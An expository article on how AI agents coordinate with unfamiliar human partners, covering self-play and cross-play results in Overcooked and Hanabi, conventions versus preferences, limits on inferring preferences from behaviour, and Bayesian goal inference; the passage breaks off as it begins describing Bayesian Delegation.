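# Inferring a partner's preferences or learning robust conventions: how AI agents can cooperate with unfamiliar people

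## What it takes to work with a person the agent has never met

Human–AI coordination research studies agents that share a task with people. An agent here is a program that observes a situation and chooses actions in it, such as one that controls a video game character or a household robot. Most of these agents learn by practicing, usually with other programs. They later work with people they have never met, whose habits and aims may be unlike anything the agents encountered in training.

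In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) paired trained agents with people in a simplified version of Overcooked, a game in which two cooks make soup together. One kitchen was a loop around a central counter. Agents that had practised only with copies of themselves had learned to travel in a fixed direction, clockwise or anticlockwise, for each part of the job, but people had no fixed direction. When an agent and a person met head-on, the agent kept walking into the person until the person gave way.

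Such agents can also fail by doing nothing useful. In a *PopGen* (2026) experiment, an agent with the same kind of training worked with a simulated cook that plated and served soup but never fetched onions. Onions were the only thing missing, but the agent put none in a pot over 50 episodes. When paired with a cook that filled the pots but didn't switch them on, the agent picked up a dish about 22 times per episode and never started the cooking.

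Researchers have proposed two broad remedies, and many systems use elements of both. One is to have the agent infer from a person's behaviour what that person wants or is about to do, and plan around it. The other is robust training, which prepares the agent in advance to behave in ways that work with almost any partner. Strouse, McKee and colleagues, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, attribute the failures to agents overfitting to the partners they trained with. If that is right, the remedy is to change the training.

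### Terms, and the quantity to maximise

An agent's policy gives the probability that it takes each possible action after any history of observations. A reward is the number a player receives at each step of the game. In a common-payoff game, all players receive the same reward, so no player gains from another's loss. "Partner" here means the other player in such a game, human or artificial.

Write π for the agent's policy and σ for the partner's. Their expected joint return over an episode of H steps is

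J(π, σ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H],

where r₁ is the shared reward at the first step, and so on, and the average runs over every chance event in the game and in the two policies. An agent meant for strangers should do well on average over the people it will meet. If D is the distribution of those people's policies, the aim is to choose π so as to

maximise E[J(π, σ)], with σ drawn from D.

*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) states the training objective of population methods in this form. Nobody has D, so these methods use a set of simulated partners instead, in the hope that real people will be similar to them.

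Inference starts instead from the best response, the policy that earns the most against a given σ. Shoham and Leyton-Brown (2009), in *Multiagent Systems*, point out that a player who knew how the others would act would face only an ordinary single-player problem. The agent does not know σ, but it can watch the partner and narrow σ down. The two remedies overlap because a policy takes in the history of play, so the policy that maximises the average over D will also use the partner's early moves wherever they are informative.

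Self-play replaces the unknown partner with the agent itself and maximises their expected score, J(π, π). The standard check is cross-play, which trains several agents separately and measures J(πᵢ, πⱼ) for agents i and j from different runs. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) reports this test for the card game Hanabi, where the maximum score is 25. Self-play agents averaged 23.97 with the partner they had trained with and 2.52 with agents from other runs of the same method. Cross-play is easy to run because it needs no people. A low score suggests that an agent will also do poorly with humans, but a high score is weaker evidence that it will do well, because agents trained by the same method may share its quirks.

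Zero-shot coordination means cooperating well, from the first encounter, with a partner never met in training. Hu and colleagues defined it more narrowly. In their setting, independent designers must agree on a learning rule but cannot agree on the strategies it produces, and the partner is also assumed to come from a method built for strangers. Later work mostly drops that assumption about the partner and counts any unfamiliar partner, including people. The term has that wider meaning here. Ad hoc teamwork, a related field, allows time to learn about teammates during the interaction.

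### Why self-play is safe in chess and unsafe in a kitchen

Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess and Go, and those programs still played well against humans because both are two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. If the agent's payoff is u(π, σ), the opponent's is −u(π, σ).

1. For each policy π, find the reply σ that hurts the agent most. This gives the policy's worst case.
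2. Choose the policy whose worst case is best. Its payoff is the value of the game, v = max over π of min over σ of u(π, σ).
3. Self-play pushes towards that policy. Whenever the learner leaves a weakness, its copy profits by exploiting it, and the learner then profits by closing it.
4. A human opponent plays some σ, and step 1 already allowed for every σ. The agent therefore gets at least v, and an opponent's mistake can only add to that.

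Step 3 needs a qualification, because the simplest forms of self-play can cycle instead of converging, for instance in games with hidden information such as poker. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers this problem. Better-designed algorithms do converge, and Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play can in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game with enough computing power.

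A small game tree, adapted from Carroll and colleagues, shows what changes when a game is cooperative. The agent moves first, the other player sees the move and responds, and the game ends with one of four payoffs to the agent.

| | Other player answers left | Other player answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes left | 1 | 8 |
| Agent goes right | 3 | 7 |

Suppose first that the other player is an opponent who wants the number to be low. The agent would get 1 by going left and 3 by going right, so it goes right. If the opponent makes a mistake, the agent gets 7.

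Suppose both players now receive the number in the table. With a competent partner, going left earns each player 8 and going right earns 7, so the agent goes left. But if the partner then blunders, both get 1, the worst result in the tree. If the partner picks the wrong branch with probability e, going left is worth 8 − 7e on average and going right is worth 7 − 4e, so right is the better move once e exceeds one third. An agent cannot learn this through self-play, because its partner is a copy of itself that soon stops making the mistake.

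Planning for the worst possible partner does not solve the problem of working with a stranger. In one of the standard Overcooked kitchens, neither cook can deliver a soup alone. If the partner stands still, the team scores zero whatever the agent does, so every policy has the same worst case and the agent cannot use it to choose between them.

Cooperation can also fail when neither partner makes a mistake. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Game Theory Week 1*, give the example of two drivers approaching each other in a country without traffic rules. Both receive 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. "Both keep left" and "both keep right" are each an equilibrium, meaning that neither driver gains by changing sides alone. But if one driver keeps left and the other keeps right, they crash. This cannot happen in two-player zero-sum games because, as Bard, Foerster and colleagues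 (2019) explain in *The Hanabi Challenge*, the equilibria there are interchangeable, so each player can follow a different one without doing worse. For cooperative games, Bakhtin and colleagues use the example of language. An agent that learned to communicate purely by self-play would almost certainly not arrive at English, even with unlimited computing power.

Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances and betrayals, comes close to a controlled comparison. Bakhtin and colleagues report that DORA, an earlier agent that learned by self-play without human data, reached superhuman strength in a two-player zero-sum version of the game. In the full game, it did very well among copies of itself but badly among agents that played like humans. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) extends self-play's guarantee to larger games that nearly break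 down into zero-sum contests between pairs. A two-player game with one shared score is outside that class too.

### Overcooked and Hanabi

Much of the evidence on these questions comes from two games. One is a research version of Overcooked, built by Carroll and colleagues, in which two cooks move on a grid. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, wait, or interact with the tile in front of it. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps while the soup cooks, pour it into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each soup earns the team 20 points. Both cooks see the whole kitchen, and dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes.

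Five kitchens have become the standard test. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents separately on each kitchen and measured their average scores in self-play and cross-play.

| Layout | What the cooks must coordinate | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Moving in a tight space without colliding | 259 | 257 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work so that each cook does what its side of the kitchen favours | 278 | 278 |
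| Coordination Ring | Choosing a direction of travel around a loop | 214 | 96 |
| Forced Coordination | Handing over ingredients and dishes, since neither cook can serve alone | 199 | 138 |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions across a counter instead of carrying them round | 163 | 59 |

In the first two kitchens, separately trained agents work together as well as copies of the same agent do. In Coordination Ring, the team delivers about six fewer soups per episode when the partner changes.

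Gessler and colleagues argue that the loss comes mostly from agents reaching situations they never saw in training, rather than from clashing conventions. They collected situations from games between different agents and used them as starting points for further self-play. Different policies never trained together, so they had no chance to agree on conventions. The gap between self-play and cross-play still shrank, from 61 points to 8 in Forced Coordination, from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit and from 118 to 71 in Coordination Ring. Unfamiliar situations therefore explain much of the failure, accounting for most of the gap in Forced Coordination but less than half of it in Coordination Ring.

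Hanabi is a card game for a team of two to five players, who hold their cards facing outwards so that each sees everyone's hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, with ranks from 1 to 5, and the team tries to build one stack per colour in rising order. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names one colour or one rank and points out all the matching cards in another player's hand. The team starts with eight hint tokens, uses one for each hint, and regains one when a player discards a card or completes a stack. The team loses one of its three lives each time a player plays a wrong card, and under the published rules it scores zero if it loses all three. Otherwise it scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25.

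Bard and colleagues calculate that a Hanabi team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards it needs. Good players therefore read meaning into the choice of hint. A player who is told that a card is red, when its colour seems irrelevant, may conclude that the card is playable because the hint would otherwise have no purpose. Self-play agents develop such codes too, but theirs can be arbitrary. Hu and colleagues describe an agent that hinted one particular colour to mean that it would discard its first card, while an agent from another training run took the same hint as a signal to play its second. The difficulty in Hanabi is getting two players to attach the same meaning to an action, whereas in Overcooked everything is in plain view and the difficulty is in movement, timing and the division of labour.

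### Not knowing the actions, and not knowing the goal

An agent can be ignorant about a stranger in two ways. One is to know what the person is trying to achieve but not how they will go about it. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a person who stands near both a finished soup and the dish dispenser, in a kitchen where the team would gain more if the person fetched an onion and left the serving to the agent. The person goes for a dish. An agent that expects the person to play perfectly also goes for a dish, so no one fetches the onion. Both wanted to serve soups as fast as possible, and the agent was wrong only about the person's next few steps.

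The agent may also not know the goal. Suppose the kitchen has tomatoes too, and only the person knows which soup is wanted. The reward now depends on a hidden variable θ, and the joint return becomes J(π, σ; θ). Predicting the person's movements perfectly is no longer enough to know what would help, because the same walk to the counter could serve several goals. Not knowing how the person behaves also makes the goal harder to infer, since inferring a goal from actions requires assumptions about how people turn goals into actions.

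Most Overcooked research studies the first kind of ignorance, since every agent learns the scoring rule in training. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* that the original five kitchens offer only onions and a single recipe, so an agent is uncertain only about where its partner will go. For their own tests they chose a kitchen with tomatoes and three recipes. Zhang and colleagues report more than 700 papers on zero-shot coordination in Overcooked, and say that almost all of them concentrate on covering the range of possible partners. Research on assistance mostly studies the second kind, often through assistance games. In the basic set-up, as Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe it in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, a human and a robot share a reward that the robot has to learn during the task.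 Results from one body of work do not automatically carry over to the other, so a high score in Coordination Ring is not evidence that an agent can find out what somebody wants.

### What counts as a partner model

Writers on both approaches use the terms "model-based" and "model-free", but not always with the same meaning. In reinforcement learning, a model-based agent learns how the world changes in response to its actions and uses that knowledge to plan, while a model-free agent learns directly which actions lead to high reward. When the world includes a person, the model can take more than one form. In human–robot interaction (HRI), *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of robot. One has no model of the human, one predicts human actions with a black-box model, and one has a "theory of mind", which assumes that the human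 is pursuing some reward and tries to learn what it is.

The narrower question here is whether an agent keeps an explicit partner model while it plays, meaning a separate component that estimates the partner's goal, skill or next action. Labels such as "model-free" don't settle this. Carroll and colleagues trained one agent by model-free learning with a program that imitated recorded human play. That human model shaped the agent's habits, but the agent does not use it during a game, so it has no explicit partner model. Their planning agent does have one, because it looks up the imitator's predicted move before choosing its own. The agent of Yang and colleagues also learns by a model-free algorithm, but it has an explicit partner model because separate networks estimate where an unseen partner is and what that partner will do next. Zhang and colleagues' agent is harder to classify. In training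 it learns to predict the next state of the whole game, including the partner, and its internal activity comes to reflect how skilled the partner is, but no separate component estimates that skill.

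## Arbitrary conventions and real preferences

Someone who always walks clockwise round a kitchen and someone who always picks up tomatoes look much alike to an agent, because both have a regular habit that it could learn to predict. But the first person might be just as happy to walk the other way if the agent did too, while the second may want tomato soup and be disappointed with anything else. If so, the clockwise walk is only a convention and the choice of tomatoes reflects a preference. The agent needs to learn different things in the two cases, and its mistakes have different consequences.

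### Conventions and focal points

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of conventions in a 1969 book. Lewis starts from coordination problems, in which people can match their actions for mutual benefit in more than one way. The full definition appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). It concerns some regularity R in how a group of people behave in a situation that keeps recurring. R is a convention if:

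1. everyone follows R;
2. everyone expects the others to follow it;
3. everyone ranks the possible combinations of actions in roughly the same way;
4. once all but one follow R, everyone wants the last person to follow it too;
5. some other regularity, incompatible with R, would have the same support if people followed that one instead.

These facts must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions. Driving on the right fits the definition because driving on the left would also work if everyone did it.

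Strangers do not meet the second condition. Two copies of a self-play agent that always circle clockwise have something close to a convention, but a person who has just joined them has no reason to expect them to circle clockwise.

People can often coordinate without an existing convention. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published in 1960), which Lewis drew on, the economist Thomas Schelling describes a couple who lose each other in a department store. Each tries to think of a meeting place that will be obvious to both. Schelling calls such a choice a focal point. In an informal survey, he asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if they and their partner named the same one. Thirty-six chose heads and six chose tails. Two of these people picked at random would match about three times in four, compared with half the time if they had tossed coins.

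A place's uniqueness, as well as its prominence, helped people choose the same one. On a map with one house and many crossroads, all eleven people who chose the house would have met, while the four who chose crossroads picked four different ones. *The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) tested these games experimentally, and later experiments have confirmed that labels help people coordinate when every way of matching has the same payoff.

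Which option seems prominent depends on people's backgrounds. Most of Schelling's respondents chose Grand Central Station as a place to meet in New York, and Schelling notes that this may be because they lived in New Haven, Connecticut. An agent that has practised only with copies of itself has no such background, so heads and tails are interchangeable symbols to it.

### One kitchen, two payoff tables

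Suppose an agent and a person work in a ring-shaped kitchen. On each lap, they receive a reward of 10 if they walk in the same direction and 0 if they collide.

| | Person goes clockwise | Person goes anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| Agent goes clockwise | 10 | 0 |
| Agent goes anticlockwise | 0 | 10 |

Swapping the labels "clockwise" and "anticlockwise" throughout leaves the table unchanged. If the person goes clockwise with probability p, the agent earns 10p on average by going clockwise and 10(1 − p) by going anticlockwise, so it should choose whichever direction the person is more likely to take. It only needs to predict the person's next move. A wrong guess loses the reward of 10, but the agent learns of the mistake at once from the collision and can turn round. It could also set off first and let the person follow, which leaves the person no worse off.

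Now suppose they are filling a pot together. The person values tomato soup at 10 and onion soup at 4, and a mixture is worthless.

| | Person adds tomatoes | Person adds onions |
|---|---|---|
| Agent adds tomatoes | 10 | 0 |
| Agent adds onions | 0 | 4 |

Here swapping the labels changes the game, because it would make onion soup the better outcome. Knowing the person's values also changes how the agent should act on a prediction. If the person adds tomatoes with probability r, tomatoes earn the agent 10r on average and onions earn 4(1 − r). Tomatoes are the better choice whenever r is above two sevenths, so if r is between two sevenths and one half, the agent should choose tomatoes even though the person is more likely to add onions.

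The agent usually will not know these values. Suppose half the people it meets prefer tomato soup and half prefer onion, all by this margin, and everyone goes along with the agent's choice. An agent that chooses without knowing the person's taste earns an average of 7 per soup, and one that knows it earns 10, so learning the person's taste adds 3 per soup. In the ring, learning which way a person would have walked adds nothing if everyone follows the agent's lead.

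The mistakes in the second table are also harder to notice. If the agent starts an onion soup for someone who wanted tomato, and that person goes along with it, they work together smoothly but lose 6 on every soup. A scoreboard that counted all soups equally would show no loss.

By Lewis's definition, a team stuck making onion soup could be following a convention. Neither cook wants the other to switch alone and ruin the pot, and if both had been making tomato soup, they would have kept making it for the same reason. Lewis requires only that people would also keep to the alternative once they had adopted it, even if it is better or worse. Here, "convention" covers only cases where another choice would have worked equally well.

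In *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) give an example from Overcooked. Their Distant Tomato kitchen accepts soups of three onions or three tomatoes, but tomatoes take much more walking. They trained an agent with simulated partners that had all settled on onion soup. When its partner put tomatoes in the pot, the agent added onions and spoiled the soup. The partner's preference for tomatoes conflicts with the fastest way to score, but the agent still has to go along with it to score well, because a pot started with tomatoes is worth something only if the other cook adds tomatoes too.

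### Habits, lopsided conventions and taught systems

Many real cases fall between the two tables. A cook who has walked clockwise for years may come to dislike the other direction, so that matching clockwise gives a payoff of 10 and matching anticlockwise gives 8. The direction was arbitrary at first, but changing it would now lower the payoff.

Lewis expected something similar to happen in groups. Once people know that others expect and want them to conform, they have a reason to do so, and others may reproach or distrust those who don't. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objects that this shows only a tendency, since rational people could follow a convention without treating it as a norm. The tendency still matters to an agent's designers, because an agent that walks the wrong way round may annoy people as well as collide with them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other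 philosophers regard arbitrariness as a matter of degree. Cailin O'Connor, for instance, measures it by how likely a particular solution was to emerge.

A convention can also favour one side. In another of Schelling's games, players A and B each choose heads or tails and win nothing unless they match. If both choose heads, A gets $3 and B gets $2, and if both choose tails the prizes are reversed. Sixteen of 22 A players and 15 of 22 B players chose heads. Schelling concludes that players accept an unfavourable focal point because they need to agree on something, and that together they did much better than chance. But almost all of the gain over chance went to the A players. Pairing the two groups at random gives A players about $1.66 each and B players about $1.25, while tossing coins would have given both an average of $1.25. In later, similar games that the economist Vincent Crawford and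 others tested in 2008, payoff differences as small as 2 per cent made players match less often than if they had chosen at random.

In the kitchen, the equivalent is a division of labour in which one cook does most of the walking. This is easier to resolve when the other cook is an agent that shares the person's reward, because the agent has no separate interest in walking less. It only has to learn the person's preference about which job to avoid.

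A taught system removes the need to guess. Schelling imagines a sign in the department store telling separated couples to meet at the information booth. Couples who have read the sign know where to meet, even if another spot would have been more convenient. Expert Hanabi players who have learned an agreed meaning for each hint are in much the same position. The philosopher Tyler Burge considers such practices arbitrary in that people could have learned, with about the same effort, an incompatible system that did roughly the same job. An agent cannot work out from the rules of Hanabi which system its partner learned, and other-play, a training method that discourages reliance on interchangeable labels, does not supply that knowledge either. The agent has to learn the system from records of play or from instruction. A taught system need not be arbitrary throughout, however, since some sets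 of hint meanings may earn more points than others.

### Why watching someone may not be enough

A cook who fetches tomatoes every time may like tomato soup, or the tomatoes may be closer than the onions, or the cook may think the agent expects tomatoes or may never have noticed the onions. Two formal results show how little an agent can infer about a partner's preferences from behaviour without further assumptions.

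Lemma 5.1 from Yu and colleagues concerns what they call a hidden-utility game. The agent tries to maximise the task reward, Rₜ, while the partner tries to maximise a second reward, R_w, which only the partner can see. By the lemma, for any policy π that chooses actions, possibly at random, based only on the current state, there is some R_w for which the game has an equilibrium where the partner plays π. The lemma does not cover people who change their behaviour as they learn about the agent.

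Yu and colleagues use the lemma to justify a training method that creates varied partners by giving them varied rewards, since some reward can produce any fixed way of playing. But the lemma is so easy to satisfy that it reveals a problem for inference. If R_w is zero everywhere, the partner is indifferent between all policies, so π is as good as any other and the agent only has to respond well to it. Finding a reward that fits a person's behaviour is therefore very little evidence of what the person wants. A reward for walking clockwise fits a cook who circles clockwise out of habit just as well as one who enjoys it.

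Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, go further by allowing for irrationality. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a planner that turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's reasoning and biases. They also assume that the observer already knows the whole policy π, meaning what the person would do in every state, so more observation would add nothing.

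Even then, any reward whatever is compatible with the behaviour. For every π and every R there is a planner with p(R) = π, namely the planner that ignores the reward and always outputs π. Suppose π is the behaviour of the cook who always fetches tomatoes. Each of these descriptions predicts it perfectly:

| Planner | Reward | The cook, on this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Has no preferences and just behaves this way |
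| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in π, 0 for any other | Wants to make exactly these moves |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in π, 0 for any other | Dislikes these moves and always does the worst thing available |

None of these is a sensible account of a cook, and a natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argue that this does not help:

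1. Any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour yields π when the planner is applied to the reward. Its description therefore can't be much shorter than the description of π.
2. Each pair in the table can be built from π with a few extra lines of program, so it is close to the shortest possible.
3. A realistic account also has to specify the person's particular biases and wants, which makes it longer.
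4. Reversing both parts of the realistic account, so that the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way, gives the same behaviour at almost the same length.

An agent's regret is how far it falls short of the best achievable outcome. Whatever the agent does, its regret will be at least half of the worst possible under some reward that fits the evidence.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a weakness in the argument. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the true account is shortest. They therefore limit the claim to "reasonable" languages, but nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Critics also object that the same reasoning would discredit simplicity everywhere, since someone can construct a contrived rival to any theory in physics, where preferring simple theories works well. Physics differs because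 theories that make all the same predictions also lead to the same bridge design, whereas two accounts of a cook's preferences can match every movement the cook makes and still imply different answers about whether to serve tomato soup.

Rohin Shah, who worked on the Overcooked study by Carroll and colleagues, ran into the same problem in research on learning people's biases. Shah told the AI risk research podcast AXRP (2020) that a system trained only to match human behaviour can learn a planner and a reward that fit together, but that the reward on its own is basically arbitrary.

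Distinguishing conventions from preferences is one case of this wider problem. If a cook walks clockwise because others do, the explanation belongs in the planner, along with the cook's beliefs about other people, but if the cook likes walking clockwise, it belongs in the reward.

### What can tell them apart

Watching someone in varied situations helps an agent infer their preferences, provided the agent assumes something about how people plan. If an onion is right beside the pot, a cook who only wants to finish a soup will probably use it, and one who wants tomato soup will walk past. A cook who hasn't seen the onion will also walk past, so the agent must judge how likely that is. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that observing a perfectly rational person in enough environments can remove much of the ambiguity about the reward. The remaining ambiguity is mostly harmless, such as whether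 to measure the person's values on a scale of 10 or 100. Their result is about people whose rationality is unknown, for whom extra environments may not be enough.

The agent can also test a suspected convention by breaking it. If it walks anticlockwise for a lap and the person cheerfully turns round, the direction was probably arbitrary. If the person objects, or puts up with collisions rather than turn round, the direction may matter to them. This test is easy to run in the ring, but it is less informative with soup, because a polite person may give in and hide their preference.

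Corrections and questions give more direct evidence of a person's preferences. A person who moves the agent's onion away from the pot has shown that the agent did something unwelcome. An agent that can talk could ask, "Would you mind if we both made onion soup instead?", which puts the label-swapping test into words. The formal argument still applies, because a correction or an answer is also behaviour, and a sufficiently perverse planner would produce it from any reward. But learning from corrections and answers requires only the modest assumption that people usually object to what they dislike and answer such questions honestly.

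The remaining evidence comes from prior knowledge about people. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that humans constantly judge one another to be irrational and often agree about it, so they must share assumptions that they could not get from behaviour alone. In an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*, Shah described looking for assumptions that are weaker than the usual ones but still make inference possible. One option is to assume that people are roughly rational, and another is to learn how they plan from tasks where their goal is already known. An agent could watch cooks who had been asked for onion soup, then use what it learned about their detours and mistakes to interpret cooks whose orders it didn't know.

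Armstrong and Mindermann's result therefore rules out inferring preferences from behaviour without any assumptions about people. Any practical system will make some, and the important question is how much harm they do when they are wrong. In the kitchen, mistaking a convention for a preference usually does little harm, because the agent just keeps to a habit that the person would have been willing to drop. The opposite mistake can lose 6 on every soup.

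### Studying coordination on its own

When the Overcooked study came out in 2019, Shah argued that researchers could study coordination separately from preference learning. Shah considered assistance games very hard to solve at scale, partly because deep reinforcement learning struggles to learn a person's preferences and how to coordinate with them at the same time. Researchers already studied preference learning by itself, usually by leaving out the second player. To isolate coordination, Shah proposed telling the agent the true reward and studying only how it works with a person. A useful assistant would eventually need to both learn preferences and coordinate.

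This is a reasonable way to divide a hard problem, and it suits the ring, where everyone wants the same thing. But it assumes that people pursue the announced reward, which isn't always true. Yu and colleagues asked volunteers to score as highly as possible in Distant Tomato, and some still favoured tomatoes even though onion soup was the better way to score. Even a study designed to test pure coordination may therefore contain unrecognised preferences.

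In the comments on Shah's argument, a reader asked whether an agent might do better to skip learning about humans and instead learn to adapt to whichever player it met. A powerful enough agent could consider every possible kind of partner, giving simpler ones more weight, and would make only a few mistakes before finding a good description of its actual partner. Shah replied that the wider the range of partners an agent must prepare for, the less well it can coordinate with any of them. Two humans who have to say the same word, "heads" or "tails", will probably manage it, but there is no hope of doing so with an arbitrary partner. Shah also doubted that the mistakes would be few or that real systems would be powerful enough to work this way, and pointed out that updating on a person's behaviour is itself learning about humans.

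In Schelling's survey, saying "heads" would have matched 36 of the 42 respondents, or 86 per cent. But if as many possible partners say "tails" as "heads", no choice does better than 50 per cent.

The reader then narrowed the claim to an agent that learns nothing about humans in advance, and saw a drawback. Training on human data forces an agent to build a broad model of people, which its programmers can then find and use for planning. An agent that only adapts during an interaction might not separate people from their surroundings, and might treat a phone signal or a car's wheels as part of a person. Shah largely agreed and thought AI systems would eventually just work well with whatever was around them, but expected them to have a good concept of "human" by then anyway, because humans are a natural category.

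The heads-or-tails argument is strongest when there is only one attempt. Over a hundred rounds with a partner who always says "tails", an agent that copies its partner's last word loses at most once. But if the partner also copies and the two start with different words, they will swap words every round and never match. To adapt well, the agent needs some idea of how its partner adapts. Adaptation would not fix the soup problem, because if the person gives in and starts bringing onions, an agent that responds only to behaviour will keep bringing them too.

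## Inferring what a partner is doing now

Even when both cooks want the same soup, the agent has to work out which job its partner is doing, such as fetching an onion or a dish. Researchers call jobs of this size subtasks or subgoals. A cook often finishes one within a few seconds, so the agent has to identify the subtask from a handful of movements.

### Why goals are worth inferring

People read one another in this way from infancy. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) describe experiments in which babies of six to twelve months watched simple shapes move around obstacles. After seeing a shape reach a goal efficiently, the babies expected it to take the most efficient route even when the obstacles changed. They could infer the goal, the action or the surroundings from the other two. Adults have done this all their lives, so they probably expect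 a partner in the kitchen to notice where they are heading.

Goals are also useful because they still predict behaviour when the surroundings change. An agent that has learned only that its partner turns left after leaving the pot will make the wrong prediction if someone moves the onions to the right-hand wall. An agent that believes the partner is going for onions, and can plan a route to them, will predict a right turn without more training. It can also use the same method with a new partner without more training, because the method assumes only that people take fairly sensible steps towards whatever job they are doing. A belief about a particular subgoal is useful only until the cook finishes that job, but the agent can keep using the method and its beliefs about longer-lasting aims, such as the choice of recipe.

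A neural network can learn to infer goals from examples instead, but it may need a great many. Mao and colleagues cite an estimate that ToMnet, a network that learned by watching simulated agents, took 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old. A baby would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day to see that many in six months. An agent that can already plan how to reach each goal needs far less data, since it can work out what it would do if it had the partner's goal.

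### Running a planner in reverse

Inverse planning turns that question into a calculation. Baker and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation).

The left-hand side is the posterior, the agent's belief about the goal after watching some actions. The last term is the prior, the agent's belief before watching them. The middle term is the likelihood, the probability of those actions if the partner had that goal. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the agent calculates the right-hand side for every goal and rescales the results to add up to 1.

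A planner supplies the likelihood. For each goal, it estimates the value Q(a) of every available action a, counting the reward still to come and the cost of getting there. The agent then assumes that the partner is Boltzmann-rational:

P(a | goal) = exp(β Q(a)) / [sum of exp(β Q(a′)) over all available actions a′].

β represents how rational the observer assumes the partner is. At β = 0 the partner acts at random, and at large β the partner almost always picks the best action. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that every observer needs an assumption of this kind about how the partner plans.

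Suppose a partner is fetching either an onion or a dish, with equal prior probability, and can step towards the onions or towards the dishes. Stepping towards the onions is better than the alternative by 2 if the partner wants an onion, and worse by 2 if the partner wants a dish. The agent sees the partner step towards the onions twice.

| Assumed rationality β | Chance of such a step if fetching an onion | Chance if fetching a dish | Belief in "onion" after one step | After two steps |
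|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

Each step multiplies the odds in favour of the onion by exp(2β), which is about 7.4 when β is 1 and about 1.6 when β is 0.25. An agent that thinks its partner is erratic, and so uses a β of 0.25, therefore needs to see eight steps to become as confident as an agent using a β of 1 is after two. In a small kitchen, the partner may have reached the onions by then.

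The agent can also predict the partner's next action by averaging the predictions for each goal, weighted by the posterior. After one step with β = 1, it gives a probability of 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 0.79, to another step towards the onions. If the kitchen changes, the agent keeps its belief about the goal and recalculates only the predicted actions.

Cooks also change jobs, and an agent that assumes a fixed goal is slow to detect the change. Suppose the partner in the example takes two steps towards the onions and then one towards the dishes. With β = 1 and a fixed goal, the agent still gives the onions a probability of 0.88. If it instead allows a one-in-four chance, after each step, that the partner chooses afresh between the two jobs, that probability is 0.43, so the agent already considers the dishes more likely. However, allowing for changes also makes the agent a little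 less sure of goals that haven't changed.

Baker and colleagues tested several versions of the calculation against human judgement. In the first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through small mazes with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with a model in which the goal could change, compared with 0.82 for a model with one fixed goal. But a rule that used only the dot's latest move, and favoured goals in that direction, reached 0.96. In a second experiment, people judged which goal the dot had been pursuing earlier in its path. The correlations were 0.95 for the changing-goal model and 0.91 for the rule.

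The simple rule failed mainly where the earlier path mattered. In some mazes, the dot moved around a wall that had a gap in it. Going through the gap would have been quicker if the dot were heading for goal B, so people judged goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, even when the latest steps fitted both goals equally well. The rule gave the two goals about the same probability.

A third experiment tested whether people can use what they learn about a goal to predict movement from a new starting point. After watching a dot travel to its goal from one or more starting points, 23 people predicted its route from somewhere new. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with those of a model that could infer an intermediate stop, but only 0.54 with those of an extended version of the simple rule. Inferring a goal therefore helps more when an agent has to predict behaviour in a situation it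 hasn't seen. An agent that only needs to know where its partner is going in the next second may do nearly as well by watching which way the partner is facing. In all three experiments, though, people observed a single dot, whereas an agent in a kitchen also has to decide what to do itself.

### Bayesian Delegation

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Too many cooks*, built that decision into a method called Bayesian Delegation. They used their own cooking game, in which the cooks chop vegetables, plate them and deliver the dish within 100 time steps, without communicating. One of the three kitchens was open, another had a narrow passage between its two halves, and a counter divided the third completely. The three recipes were a chopped tomato, a tomato and a lettuce served separately, and a mixed salad.

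At every time step, each agent does the following:

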